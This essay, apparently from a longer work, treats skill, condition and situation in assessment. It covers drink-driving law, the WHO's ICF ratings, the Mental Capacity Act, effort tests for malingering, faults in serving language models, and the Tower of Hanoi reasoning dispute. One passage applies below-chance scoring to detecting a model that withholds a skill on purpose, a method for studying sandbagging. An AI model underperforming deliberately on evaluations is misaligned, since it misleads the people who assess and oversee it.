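Even for alcohol, crash data cannot show whether a drunk driver rolled his car because he steered badly or because he chose to go too fast. A chapter on alcohol at the website Science Serving Society makes this point and adds that laboratory research mostly studies the first cause. A drunk man who can still steer but no longer cares about driving well is plainly in a changed condition, but he fits awkwardly into Sosa's account, which concerns what happens when he tries.

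Drink-driving law treats a driver's condition separately from his skill. In the United States the blood alcohol limit is 0.08%, and a driver above it breaks the law even if he is driving perfectly. The licence test covers skill. Separate tests make sense because skill changes slowly, so one test can serve for years, whereas a driver's condition can change within an evening and has to be checked at the time. A breath test takes a few minutes, and the officer does not have to know how well the driver drives when sober.

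The law can therefore punish the safer of two drivers. Suppose a novice has five times the crash risk of an experienced driver when both are sober. If the experienced driver drinks up to the limit, his risk roughly quadruples and is still lower than the novice's. But he can avoid the added risk by not drinking, while the novice can gain experience only by driving.

*State awareness, risk awareness and calibration*, from the Dutch road safety research institute SWOV, makes almost the same distinctions as Sosa. It defines a road user's capability as the sum of driving skill and fitness to drive, and whether that capability is enough depends on the demands of the traffic. Fitness includes lasting limits from illness or old age as well as the effects of fatigue and drink. A man with night blindness may never recover, but he can drive safely by driving only in daylight. Under SWOV's definition,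 his night blindness is a chronic limit on his fitness. If condition were defined as a passing state, his eyesight would have to count as part of his skill.

Rules that improve people's condition can worsen their situation. Tewari and colleagues report that after New York limited trainee doctors' hours, hospital deaths did not change but complications became more common. Another study found more complications when a colleague covered for a patient's usual doctor. A tired doctor who knows the patient may give better care than a rested one who does not.

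### Capacity and performance in the ICF

Therapists often need to know how much of a patient's difficulty comes from her surroundings. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Functioning, Disability and Health (ICF) gives them two ratings for activities such as walking or dressing. The University of Sydney's *ICF at a glance* (2023) defines "capacity" as what a person can do in a standardised environment, often during a clinical assessment, and "performance" as what she does in her usual environment.

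Each rating runs from 0 (no problem) to 4 (complete problem). Suppose that, after a stroke, a woman has severe difficulty walking across the clinic without help, but only mild difficulty at home, where she uses a walking frame. Her therapist records this as d450.13. The code d450 stands for walking, the first digit after the point gives her performance (1, mild), and the second gives her capacity (3, severe). The therapist can add e120+3 to record that mobility equipment helps her substantially. Replacing the plus sign with a point (e120.3) would record a substantial barrier instead.

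This woman does better at home than in the clinic, and the therapist attributes the difference to the frame. Someone who walks well in the clinic but lives up four flights of stairs may do worse at home. According to Dietitians Australia's *ICF Model Overview*, the gap between the two settings may indicate how to change the environment to improve functioning. For the person living up four flights, the obvious remedy is a lift or a new flat, and more walking practice would do little.

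The environment explains the whole gap between the two ratings only if nothing else differed between them. The therapist may have seen the patient in the morning after a good night's sleep, while her family describes how she walks in the evening. Human Kinetics' *Understanding the International Classification for Functioning Disability and Health ICF Model* quotes the WHO's definition of performance as what people "actually do", which also depends on willingness. A man who can cook may never do so because his wife enjoys it, even if his kitchen poses no obstacle. Capacity in this sense also combines skill with condition, since a patient with a fever may do badly even in the standard room.

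Disability theorists raise a deeper objection to the standard room itself. Somebody has to decide how high its steps are and whether the examiner speaks or signs, and these decisions affect who appears to have a problem. A hearing person who knows no sign language, for example, cannot follow a conversation among fluent signers that a deaf signer follows easily. *Against Normal Function* (Amundson, 2000) argues that the division of people into normal and abnormal has no basis in biology, and that the disadvantages of people assessed as abnormal come from social judgments about which kinds of human variation are acceptable. If this is right, calling a state an impairment presupposes a standard environment, so an assessment in that environment cannot be neutral evidence of what is wrong with the person.

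The objection is strong against measures that compare a person with the population. It is weaker against Dawson and Reid, whose volunteers did worse than they had a few hours earlier in the same room. Even there, somebody had to choose the task, and the sobriety tests produced a different result. Some states, such as a blood alcohol level of 0.20%, also make people worse at nearly everything in nearly every environment. Who chose the standard matters little for these states, but a great deal for deafness or for a way of walking that is slow on stairs and adequate on a ramp.

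### One decision at one time

Courts and doctors in England and Wales sometimes have to judge whether someone can decide for herself about an operation, a will or a move to a care home. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires them to assume that she has capacity unless somebody establishes that she lacks it. They may not treat her as unable to decide until "all practicable steps" to help her have failed, and they may not conclude that she is unable merely because her decision is unwise.

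Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity for a particular decision if she is unable to make it at the time in question because of an impairment or disturbance in the functioning of her mind or brain. The impairment may be permanent or temporary. Coventry City Council's public guide to the Act, also titled *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, mentions the effects of drugs or alcohol as well as illness and disability. Nobody may infer a lack of capacity merely from a person's age or appearance. Incapacity must be shown on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely than not.

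Under section 3, a person is unable to make a decision if they cannot do one or more of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate the decision. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. A woman with poor memory may therefore be able to consent to a blood test, even though she will forget the conversation within hours, and still be unable to decide whether to sell her house.

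Suppose an infection has left a patient confused in the evening, and her surgeon needs her decision about an operation that can wait a few days. The surgeon can treat the infection and ask again in the morning, which improves her condition. He can also find her hearing aid, move her to a quiet room and explain the operation with pictures, which improves her situation. If she then understands and weighs the choice, the decision is hers to make. The procedure removes other explanations for failure as far as reasonably possible and treats any failure that remains as an inability, without ever measuring skill on its own.

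That failure may still be temporary. If the operation could not wait, the surgeon might rightly find that the patient lacks capacity tonight, although her skill is intact and she will be able to use it next week. The finding applies to what she can do here and now, not to what she can do in general. The difference matters afterwards because whoever decides on her behalf has to consider whether she is likely to regain capacity and when.

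How much help counts as practicable depends on the time and staff available, so two hospitals could reach different findings about the same woman. Even so, the rule rightly requires those who doubt her ability to provide that help first, because a person wrongly judged incapable loses control over her own life.

### Scores too low for guessing

Help is no use when someone does not want to succeed. A person claiming compensation for a head injury, for example, may gain by appearing to have a worse memory than he has. Neuropsychologists, who test the mental effects of brain injury and disease, therefore include tests of effort in their examinations, commonly the Test of Memory Malingering. The examiner shows the person 50 simple drawings, then 50 pairs, each with one drawing from the set and one new one, and asks which drawing in each pair the person has seen before.

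Someone with no memory of the drawings at all would have to guess, and would get about 25 right. If X is the number of correct guesses, the probability of 18 or fewer is

P(X ≤ 18) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,18)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.032,

where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose which k answers are right. Guessing therefore produces such a low score only about 3% of the time. A score of 10 or fewer would come up about 12 times in a million. Complete loss of memory is a poor explanation for a score like that, because a person can avoid the right answer so consistently only if something in him registers which answer is right.

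The low score also gives some idea of how much he remembers. Suppose he recognises K of the drawings, deliberately picks the wrong one in those pairs, and guesses the rest. On average, he would then give K + (50 − K)/2 wrong answers. A score of 10 out of 50 means 40 wrong answers, which is what one might expect from somebody who recognised about 30 of the drawings.

The examiner in the previous section, who watched a man stall at every junction, could not do this kind of calculation because nobody knows how often a person with no skill would stall by chance. The memory test allows it because each question has two choices, so a person who remembers nothing would get about half of them right by guessing.

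Most people who feign a poor memory do not score below chance, since they get some answers right to look plausible. Examiners therefore also use a cut-off well above chance. The usual cut-off on the Test of Memory Malingering is 45 out of 50 on the second round, because most patients with genuine brain injuries score at least that high. *Detection of Inadequate Effort on Neuropsychological Testing* (Sollman and Berry, 2011) pooled studies of five forced-choice effort tests. On average, the tests correctly passed 90% of honest people and caught 69% of those who were feigning.

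Whether a 10% error rate among honest people is acceptable depends on how many of those tested are feigning. If 40 out of 100 are, the test flags about 28 of them along with 6 honest people, so 82% of those it flags are feigning. If only 10 out of 100 are, it flags about 7 of them along with 9 honest people, so most of those it flags are honest.

The main criticism concerns scores above chance but below the cut-off. Bigler (2012), in *Symptom Validity Testing, Effort, and Neuropsychological Assessment*, argues that people who score just below the cut-off may have a genuine impairment that also affects the effort test. The test requires some attention and memory, and patients with dementia often fail it while trying their best. The cut-off is based on what most patients can do, so the reasoning behind it is weakest for patients who are more impaired than most.

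This criticism largely does not apply to scores below chance, but those scores do not establish a motive. A man who misunderstood the instructions and pointed to the new drawing each time would also score far below 25. He would know the answers but would not have tried to deceive anybody, so the examiner should check that he understood the task before accusing him. Repeated testing also creates errors, because someone who honestly guesses on five separate tests has about a 15% chance of scoring 18 or less on at least one.

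### Baselines, norms and recovery in AI models

Dawson and Reid needed a rested starting point for their volunteers. An evaluator can start the same model weights from an empty context as often as needed. Unless the harness stores notes, nothing carries over from one run to the next, so practice does not distort the comparison the way it may with people. But a model has no obvious equivalent of being rested. It has no natural temperature or reasoning allowance, and an operator's default settings may be as poor a baseline as the trainee anaesthetists' ordinary working day.

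Population norms are harder to replace. The alcohol figures for a few thousand drivers are a fair guide to other drivers because human bodies respond to alcohol in broadly similar ways. Language models are far fewer, developers build them differently, and a change of settings that impairs one may not affect another. Running one model a thousand times gives precise information about that model but very little about what is normal for models. The below-chance calculation requires only a known success rate for guessing, not population norms, so an evaluator who suspects a model of withholding a skill can use it unchanged.

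People also recover without anyone teaching them anything. When a drunk driver sobers up overnight and drives well, the obvious conclusion is that he had the skill all along. Clearing a model's context can have the same effect within seconds if earlier errors in the run caused the problem. Unlike drunkenness, a bad inference setting keeps lowering the score until somebody changes it. If changing the setting raises the score, an evaluator with access to the weights can check that they did not change, which nobody can do for a driver's brain.

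The rule about practicable steps carries over less easily to AI systems. A surgeon eventually runs out of time or ways to help a confused patient, but an evaluator can nearly always try another prompt, a better tool or a larger budget and, as a last resort, train the model further. At some point, this help gives the model a new skill instead of bringing out one it already has, and the practices developed for people do not establish where that point is.

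## The same model served well and badly

A language model's closest equivalent to drunkenness is a fault in how it is run. The weights stay the same, so the model keeps its skill, but its answers get worse until somebody repairs the fault. Since 2025, developers and hosting companies have described several such cases, some in enough detail to show what went wrong in generating text from the weights.

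### Three faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell these complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, as the complaints became more frequent, and found three separate faults.

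One was a routing error that, from 5 August, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for contexts of up to a million tokens, which gave worse answers. The error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted more of them. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because after one request went to a wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too.

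A second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured some of its servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google. The software then occasionally gave a high probability to a token that rarely belongs in the text. Some answers to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters, and some programs contained obvious syntax errors. This lasted three days for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and about a week for Sonnet 4. The remaining fault, in the sampling software, sometimes discarded the best token. Anthropic confirmed it for Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it for two other models. It did not publish the share of requests that either fault affected.

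Anthropic's evaluations missed all this, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A model that writes a stray Thai word and then continues correctly can still reach the right final answer, which may be all that a benchmark grades. Anthropic also admits that it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Suppose that misrouting lowers accuracy from 80% to 60% on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the overall score falls by

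0.008 × 20 = 0.16 percentage points.

A score of 80% on a test of 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so nobody would notice the fall in the score. Even in the worst hour, the score would have fallen by only 3.2 points.

Users could notice the faults more easily, since some got one bad answer after another. But their reports were confusing because each fault caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read. The company has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working setup from a broken one, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

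### How rounding can lose the best token

The sampling fault began with a mismatch in numerical precision. Claude's software computed next-token probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The compiler, which prepares the software for the TPU, was allowed to carry out some steps in a 32-bit format instead, because that is faster on this chip. The most probable token could then differ between two steps.

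A simplified example shows how this can remove the most probable token. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.3015, which bf16 rounds to about 0.3008. One step, working in 32 bits, records the highest probability as 0.3015. The next step keeps only tokens whose probability is at least that value, but it uses the bf16 figure of 0.3008 and so drops the token. At a temperature of zero, the software should always choose the most probable token, but here the model produces something else.

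In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that the most probable token sometimes disappeared at zero temperature, so it added a workaround. In late August 2025, it rewrote the sampling code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding another bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and this method returned completely wrong results for some models and some sizes of batch (the group of requests that a chip handles together). Whether the bug appeared could depend on which operations ran before it or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools, so the same prompt might work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method and moved some steps to 32 bits, accepting a small loss of speed.

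In this case the weights had given the right token a high score, but the software that ran after them dropped it. An evaluator could have avoided the fault by reading the probabilities directly, before the sampling step, as Hu and Frank did with their pairs of sentences. This method would not have reliably avoided the fault behind the corrupted output, because there the probabilities themselves were wrong.

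### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Complaints about Claude Code returned in March 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three product changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported that the model's weights had not changed.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had found medium effort only slightly worse on most tasks and much faster. But users found Claude Code less intelligent. Most left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it more visible, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

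On 26 March, a bug began deleting Claude's record of its own reasoning. That reasoning normally stays in the context, so that on later turns Claude can see why it made an edit. Anthropic meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the software cleared all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Anthropic's engineers took more than a week to find the cause, because the bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle and an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions they tested.

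The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 in the final answer. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic later removed lines from its instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

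Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, blamed the harness rather than the models. That is right about the cause, but it doesn't settle how to classify the effects. The instruction is part of the model's situation, while the lost reasoning is part of its condition, even though the harness deleted it. Similarly, a friend who keeps filling a driver's glass is part of the driver's situation, while the alcohol in the driver's blood is part of his condition.

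### One set of weights, many hosts

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anybody with enough hardware can run the model, and many companies host it and sell access. Since the weights are the same, comparing these hosts is a natural experiment on how everything else affects performance.

Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) stated that the company's open-weight model Kimi K2 performed inconsistently from host to host. Its verifier concentrates on tool calls, the structured requests by which a model asks the surrounding software to search the web, say, or run a program. As EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* describes it, the test sends a host a fixed set of conversations and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. Let P be the share of the host's tool calls that match an occasion on which Moonshot's service also called a tool,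 and R the share of the service's tool calls that the host also made. The verifier combines the two as

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

It separately counts how many calls have the required form.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer's run of this test on vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models. Out of 4,000 requests, Kimi K2 produced 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's service and 218 on vLLM. The main cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model continued the conversation as plain text instead of answering. In some conversations, vLLM also turned an empty message into a scrap of programming notation in the middle of the prompt. It also discarded some usable calls because their identifiers did not exactly match the expected form. After repairs, valid calls rose to about 1,000 (the post gives both 1,007 and 971), with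 precision at 82%, recall at 85% and F1 at 84%.

More than 300 calls still had errors. In some, the model called a tool that was not available in that request. Moonshot's own service prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which allows only tokens that fit the available tools. The service's perfect record therefore comes partly from software outside the weights. A gap between a host and the developer's own service can mean that the host is impairing the model or that the developer's software is helping it.

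Wrong sampling settings were another common cause. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot published in 2026, attributes a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported to such settings. Moonshot's service now requires a temperature of 1.0 when the model reasons before answering. But differences between hosts turned out to be widespread, and Moonshot extended the verifier to six tests. One is a mathematics competition with very long answers, chosen to catch faults that short tests miss. For example, if a fault ruined one token in 100,000, and one ruined token spoiled the answer, it would spoil 0.2% of 200-token answers and about 45% of 60,000-token answers.

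Independent testers have compared more hosts on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reported the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis' results on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with 32 runs per host at high reasoning effort. The firm later built an index that covers tool calling, difficult academic questions and reasoning over long documents. It expresses each host's result as a percentage of the result the firm gets by running the official weights on its own machines. The last column below comes from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*.

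| Host | AIME, mid-August 2025 | AIME, 20 August 2025 | Later index (reference = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% | 97% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% | 90% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% | 104% |
| Together AI | 93.3% | 93.3% | 81% |
| Cerebras | 93.3% | 93.3% | 92% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% | 78% |

Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning setting, so every request ran at medium effort. After Microsoft updated the software, Azure matched the best hosts. The index uses different tests from the AIME, so the last column cannot show whether any host improved. But Amazon rose from the bottom of the table to the top while Together AI fell from joint first to near the bottom, which suggests that a host's result does not stay reliable for long. Ten of the 15 hosts in the index were within four points of the reference.

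Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the lowest-scoring hosts produced roughly half as many output tokens as the reference. Some hosts generated far less reasoning than others at the same requested setting, and some cut answers off. Hosts also differ in how they read and format tool calls, so some hosts of gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on a test where the reference scored 37%. These losses are avoidable, since most hosts of another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, were statistically indistinguishable from the reference.

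Not every host runs exactly the same weights. Many save memory by storing each weight with fewer bits, which is called quantization. In the AIME comparison, a host called CompactifAI scored 36.7%, but it sells heavily compressed versions of models, so its score is weak evidence of the original model's skill.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's condition can also change during a run, even when nobody changes the software. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this with a task that needs almost no knowledge or planning. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

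If a model got each turn right with the same probability p, and never corrected itself, it would complete t turns without an error with probability pᵗ. The number of turns it could complete with probability s would be about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

If accuracy per turn stays at p = 0.99, the chance of an unbroken run falls to s = 0.5 after about H = 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best model in this experiment, was nearly perfect on the first turn, yet its chance of an unbroken run fell below 50% within 15 turns, because its accuracy per turn declined. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to whatever total it had reached, so the decline was not caused by earlier wrong totals carrying over into later ones.

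Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have been responsible. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, in which they controlled the share of errors. Write A(t, e) for accuracy on turn t when a share e of the earlier answers are wrong, and A(1) for accuracy on the first turn. Then

A(1) − A(100, e) = [A(1) − A(100, 0)] + [A(100, 0) − A(100, e)].

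The first bracket is the loss after 99 turns without an error, which the researchers attribute to length. The second is the additional loss from errors. Both were above zero, and the second grew as the researchers inserted more errors. They suggest that this follows from training, because a model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another. Larger models had a smaller loss from length, but not from errors.

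Models that reason before answering, including the newest models of September 2025, did not show the effect of errors on this task. They could also carry out many more additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 failed at four when it had to answer directly, while R1, the version that reasons, managed more than 100 and GPT-5 managed over 2,100. These results are only moderately reassuring about longer work, because a model can easily redo an addition, whereas an agent that has misunderstood a program may have built an hour of work on the mistake. Kimi K2 had a related weakness on vLLM, where it tended to imitate wrongly formatted identifiers in earlier messages.

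### Length by itself

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, isolated length differently. They took short problems that models usually solve, put the information at the start of the context and the question at the end, and filled the space between with irrelevant essays. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the information and the question word for word, to check that it could still find them.

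Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, both without filler and with enough filler to bring them to 30,000 tokens. But with the filler, its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%. Accuracy still fell when the filler was blank space instead of essays. In one example, the problem stated that x₁ = 100, x₂ = x₁ and x₃ = x₂ + 46. With 25,000 spaces before the question, the model worked out that x₂ was 100, then answered that it could not find x₃ because x₂ was unknown.

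The model recited and solved each problem in separate runs, so it might have found the information in one and missed it in the other. Du and colleagues partly addressed this by blocking the model from reading the filler, leaving only the problem and the question, with their positions numbered as if they were still far apart. Accuracy fell by a similar amount. Having GPT-4o first copy out the relevant facts, then solve the problem in a new, short context, raised its score on another benchmark by up to 4%.

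Losses ranged from 13.9% to 85% across the five models and the various tasks, but not every result was a loss. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and nothing on adding up three numbers, while a Gemini model gained 6 points on the same mathematics. All five models are now old, so these percentages should not be applied to the models of 2026. But the lost reasoning in Claude Code shows that newer models still depend heavily on what their context contains, though in that case the problem was that too much had been removed from it.

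### Whether "condition" is the right word

The August 2025 faults in Anthropic's software fit the word well. The software had been working as its makers intended, stopped doing so for a few weeks, and worked as intended again after repairs.

The reasoning setting is different, because the same medium effort was a fault at Azure and a deliberate default in Claude Code. It was a fault at Azure because customers had asked for high effort and did not get it. Anthropic describes effort levels as points on a curve that trades quality against time and cost, and no single point on that curve is the healthy one. It therefore seems better to count the effort setting as part of the situation and to report a model's score at several effort levels.

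Condition and allowance still interact, since whether a context is bad depends partly on how much reasoning the model may do. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, a context full of errors harmed models that answered immediately but not reasoning models. This result fits Sosa's preference for judging conditions and situations in pairs.

Accumulated context also differs from tiredness, because a tired person who sleeps still remembers the job in the morning. Clearing a model's context removes the work along with the errors, unless the harness saves some of it. A model's tendency to do worse in long contexts is also a lasting feature of its weights, even though any particular context is temporary. Sometimes the length is part of the task. If a lawyer needs a model to compare contracts that fill 100,000 tokens, a model that fails at that length every time lacks the skill for the job, however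 well it handles two pages.

When a host compresses a model by quantizing it, any damage also lasts until the host loads the original weights. A severely compressed copy is best treated as a different model with less skill. If a mildly compressed copy matches the original within the margin of error, it hardly matters whether we treat it as a different model.

### What to record with a score

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* is a good example of how to document a test. For each reference run, it lists the chips, serving software version, numerical precision, exact weights file and startup options. Each host's result includes a date, the number of repeats and a 95% confidence interval. The repeats (three for tool calling, ten for the other two tests) show how much the score varies by chance, which readers need to know to interpret a small difference between hosts.

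The cases above suggest that an evaluator should record the number of reasoning tokens the model produced as well as the setting requested, since the two did not match at Azure. The record should also include the sampling settings, the full instructions and the harness version. For an agent, the evaluator needs to keep the context exactly as the model received it at each step, after any deletions by the harness. A transcript of what the user saw would not have revealed that Claude Code was discarding the model's reasoning. The evaluator also needs the raw output to tell whether the model failed to make a tool call or the software failed to read one.

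An outside evaluator who tests a model through a company's service cannot check most of this. The company may not disclose its serving software, and the evaluator must trust its claim that the weights are unchanged. The evaluator can partly compensate by repeating a fixed set of questions, preferably ones with long answers, before, during and after the main test, and by checking the output for strange characters and malformed code as well as wrong answers. If the results shift between repeats, something in the service has probably changed, and the evaluator should not attribute the main score to the model's skill until the company has explained the change. Steady results do not rule out a fault that was present throughout. To detect one, the evaluator needs to compare the results with those from another host or, for a closed model, with the developer's own.

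## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: limits of reasoning or limits of the test

Even when a model's software works properly, a test can understate the model's skill by requiring something besides the ability the testers care about. In June 2025, researchers began to argue over whether this had happened with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

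The method is short. To move N disks, move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the N − 1 on top of it. The number of moves M(N) is therefore 2M(N − 1) + 1, and since one disk takes one move,

M(N) = 2^N − 1.

A three-disk Tower of Hanoi takes at least 7 moves to solve, and a ten-disk one takes at least 1,023. Adding disks makes the solution longer but doesn't change the rules or the method.

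### Collapse at eight disks

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used this property in *The Illusion of Thinking* to study models that reason before answering. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model derived from R1, and OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle size, and gave the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move, and a single illegal one made the whole answer wrong.

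The researchers also used three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers must swap places in a row with one empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks.

On all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. R1 solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. Most models failed Checker Jumping from four checkers of each colour (24 moves) and River Crossing from three pairs (11 moves). Claude nearly always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the 11-move River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models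 had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training because these are rare on the web.

Two further results suggested that the token limit did not fully explain the failures. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models produced fewer reasoning tokens, even though most of them were far below their limit. The models also failed at about the same size when the prompt contained the solving algorithm. The researchers concluded that the models have trouble both finding a solution and carrying out logical steps.

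The result with the algorithm can be read another way. If a model already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, giving it the method should make no difference, and its trouble must lie in carrying the method out. Shojaee and colleagues answer that Checker Jumping is less familiar and that the algorithm did not help there either. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle is a search that tries moves and backs out of dead ends. The model still has to find the right moves, so the comparison does not cleanly separate finding a solution from executing one.

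### Impossible crossings and early stops

On 10 June, Lawsen (2025) published *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that blamed the test. The comment, most of which Claude Opus wrote, made one objection that nobody disputes. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, but the Apple researchers had included such puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. Those zeros were grading errors and carry no information about skill, condition or situation. The researchers have since restricted their analysis to fewer than six pairs, and they point out that most of the models were already failing at three pairs.

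Lawsen's objection about the output limit held up less well. At about 10 tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit is enough for a list of moves for 12 disks, which takes 40,950 tokens, but not for 13, which takes 81,910. The first version of the comment assumed that a model must rewrite its whole list at each step, which would exhaust the limit at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Readers objected that models don't do this. In the revised version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and argues instead that models choose to stop early. In one replication, a model broke off its list "to avoid making this too long".

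If a model stops early only because of a limit on output, the moves it has listed should be correct. Shojaee and colleagues instead found illegal moves early in the lists. With eight disks, the first one typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with ten disks around move 100 of 1,023. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, on seven disks. After 22 correct moves, the model listed a move that put disk 5 on top of disk 3, an error that a limit on output cannot explain. It listed illegal moves for another 40 lines and then stated that all the disks had arrived, about halfway through the 127 moves required.

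### One mistake in a thousand moves

Long solutions are hard to get right even for someone who knows the method. As with the running totals that Sinha and colleagues tested, a constant accuracy p per move, with independent errors and no corrections, gives a flawless solution with probability

P(N) = p^(2^N − 1).

If errors are independent, a solver that makes one mistake per thousand moves on average has about a 36% chance (0.999^1023) of completing the 1,023 moves of a ten-disk puzzle without a mistake.

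| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Flawless at 99% per move | At 99.9% | At 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | about 0 | about 0 | 4% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success, since P(N + 1) = p × P(N)². A score can therefore drop steeply between eight and twelve disks even if p, the solver's accuracy on each move, stays the same.

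Lawsen makes a similar calculation per token and objects that it leaves out self-correction. This is easy to add, because if the solver repairs a share c of its mistakes, the effective error rate per move is (1 − p)(1 − c). Repairing 90% of mistakes raises accuracy per move from 99.9% to 99.99%, and the chance of solving ten disks from 36% to 90%.

So a model could know the method and still fail at ten disks, but the calculation does not show that the models knew it. A solver that had only memorised the solutions for up to seven disks would also do well on small puzzles and fail on large ones. The position of the errors is better evidence than the score. If the error rate were constant, the first mistake should come at about the same point however many disks there are. But Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks and got past move 100 with ten. A first mistake around move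 100 also implies an accuracy of roughly 99% per move, and at that rate Claude should have solved only about 73% of five-disk puzzles, but it solved nearly all of them. Its accuracy per move evidently fell as the puzzle grew.

Random sampling could cause small, independent errors, because the software occasionally picks an improbable token. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running R1 at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the most probable token. R1 then failed at eight disks, where it had sometimes succeeded with ordinary sampling. Bad luck in sampling does not explain these failures, because the model's most probable continuation was wrong at some point in each solution.

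A long run of legal moves is weaker evidence that a model knows the method than it appears to be. The simulator accepted any legal move, so a model could make many of them without bringing the stack closer to the third peg. To show that a model was following the method, an evaluator would have to compare its moves with the shortest solution.

A solver that knows the method and makes each move with 99.9% accuracy still cannot reliably solve ten disks, which takes about a thousand moves. Knowing a procedure and carrying it out a thousand times without a slip are different skills, so failing at the second does not prove that a model lacks the first. The second skill still matters to anyone who wants a model to update a thousand records unsupervised.

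### Smaller portions

Several groups have repeated the experiment without the output limit. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, then started a new request from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. They infer that the difficulty comes from the puzzle's complexity, not the length of the output.

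That inference goes a little too far. Shorter requests keep the output within the limit, but the model still has to get all 255 moves right, so errors compound as before. At 99% accuracy per move, it would solve eight disks only 8% of the time, regardless of how the moves were divided. The experiment does rule out the output limit as the whole explanation, which is what it was designed to test.

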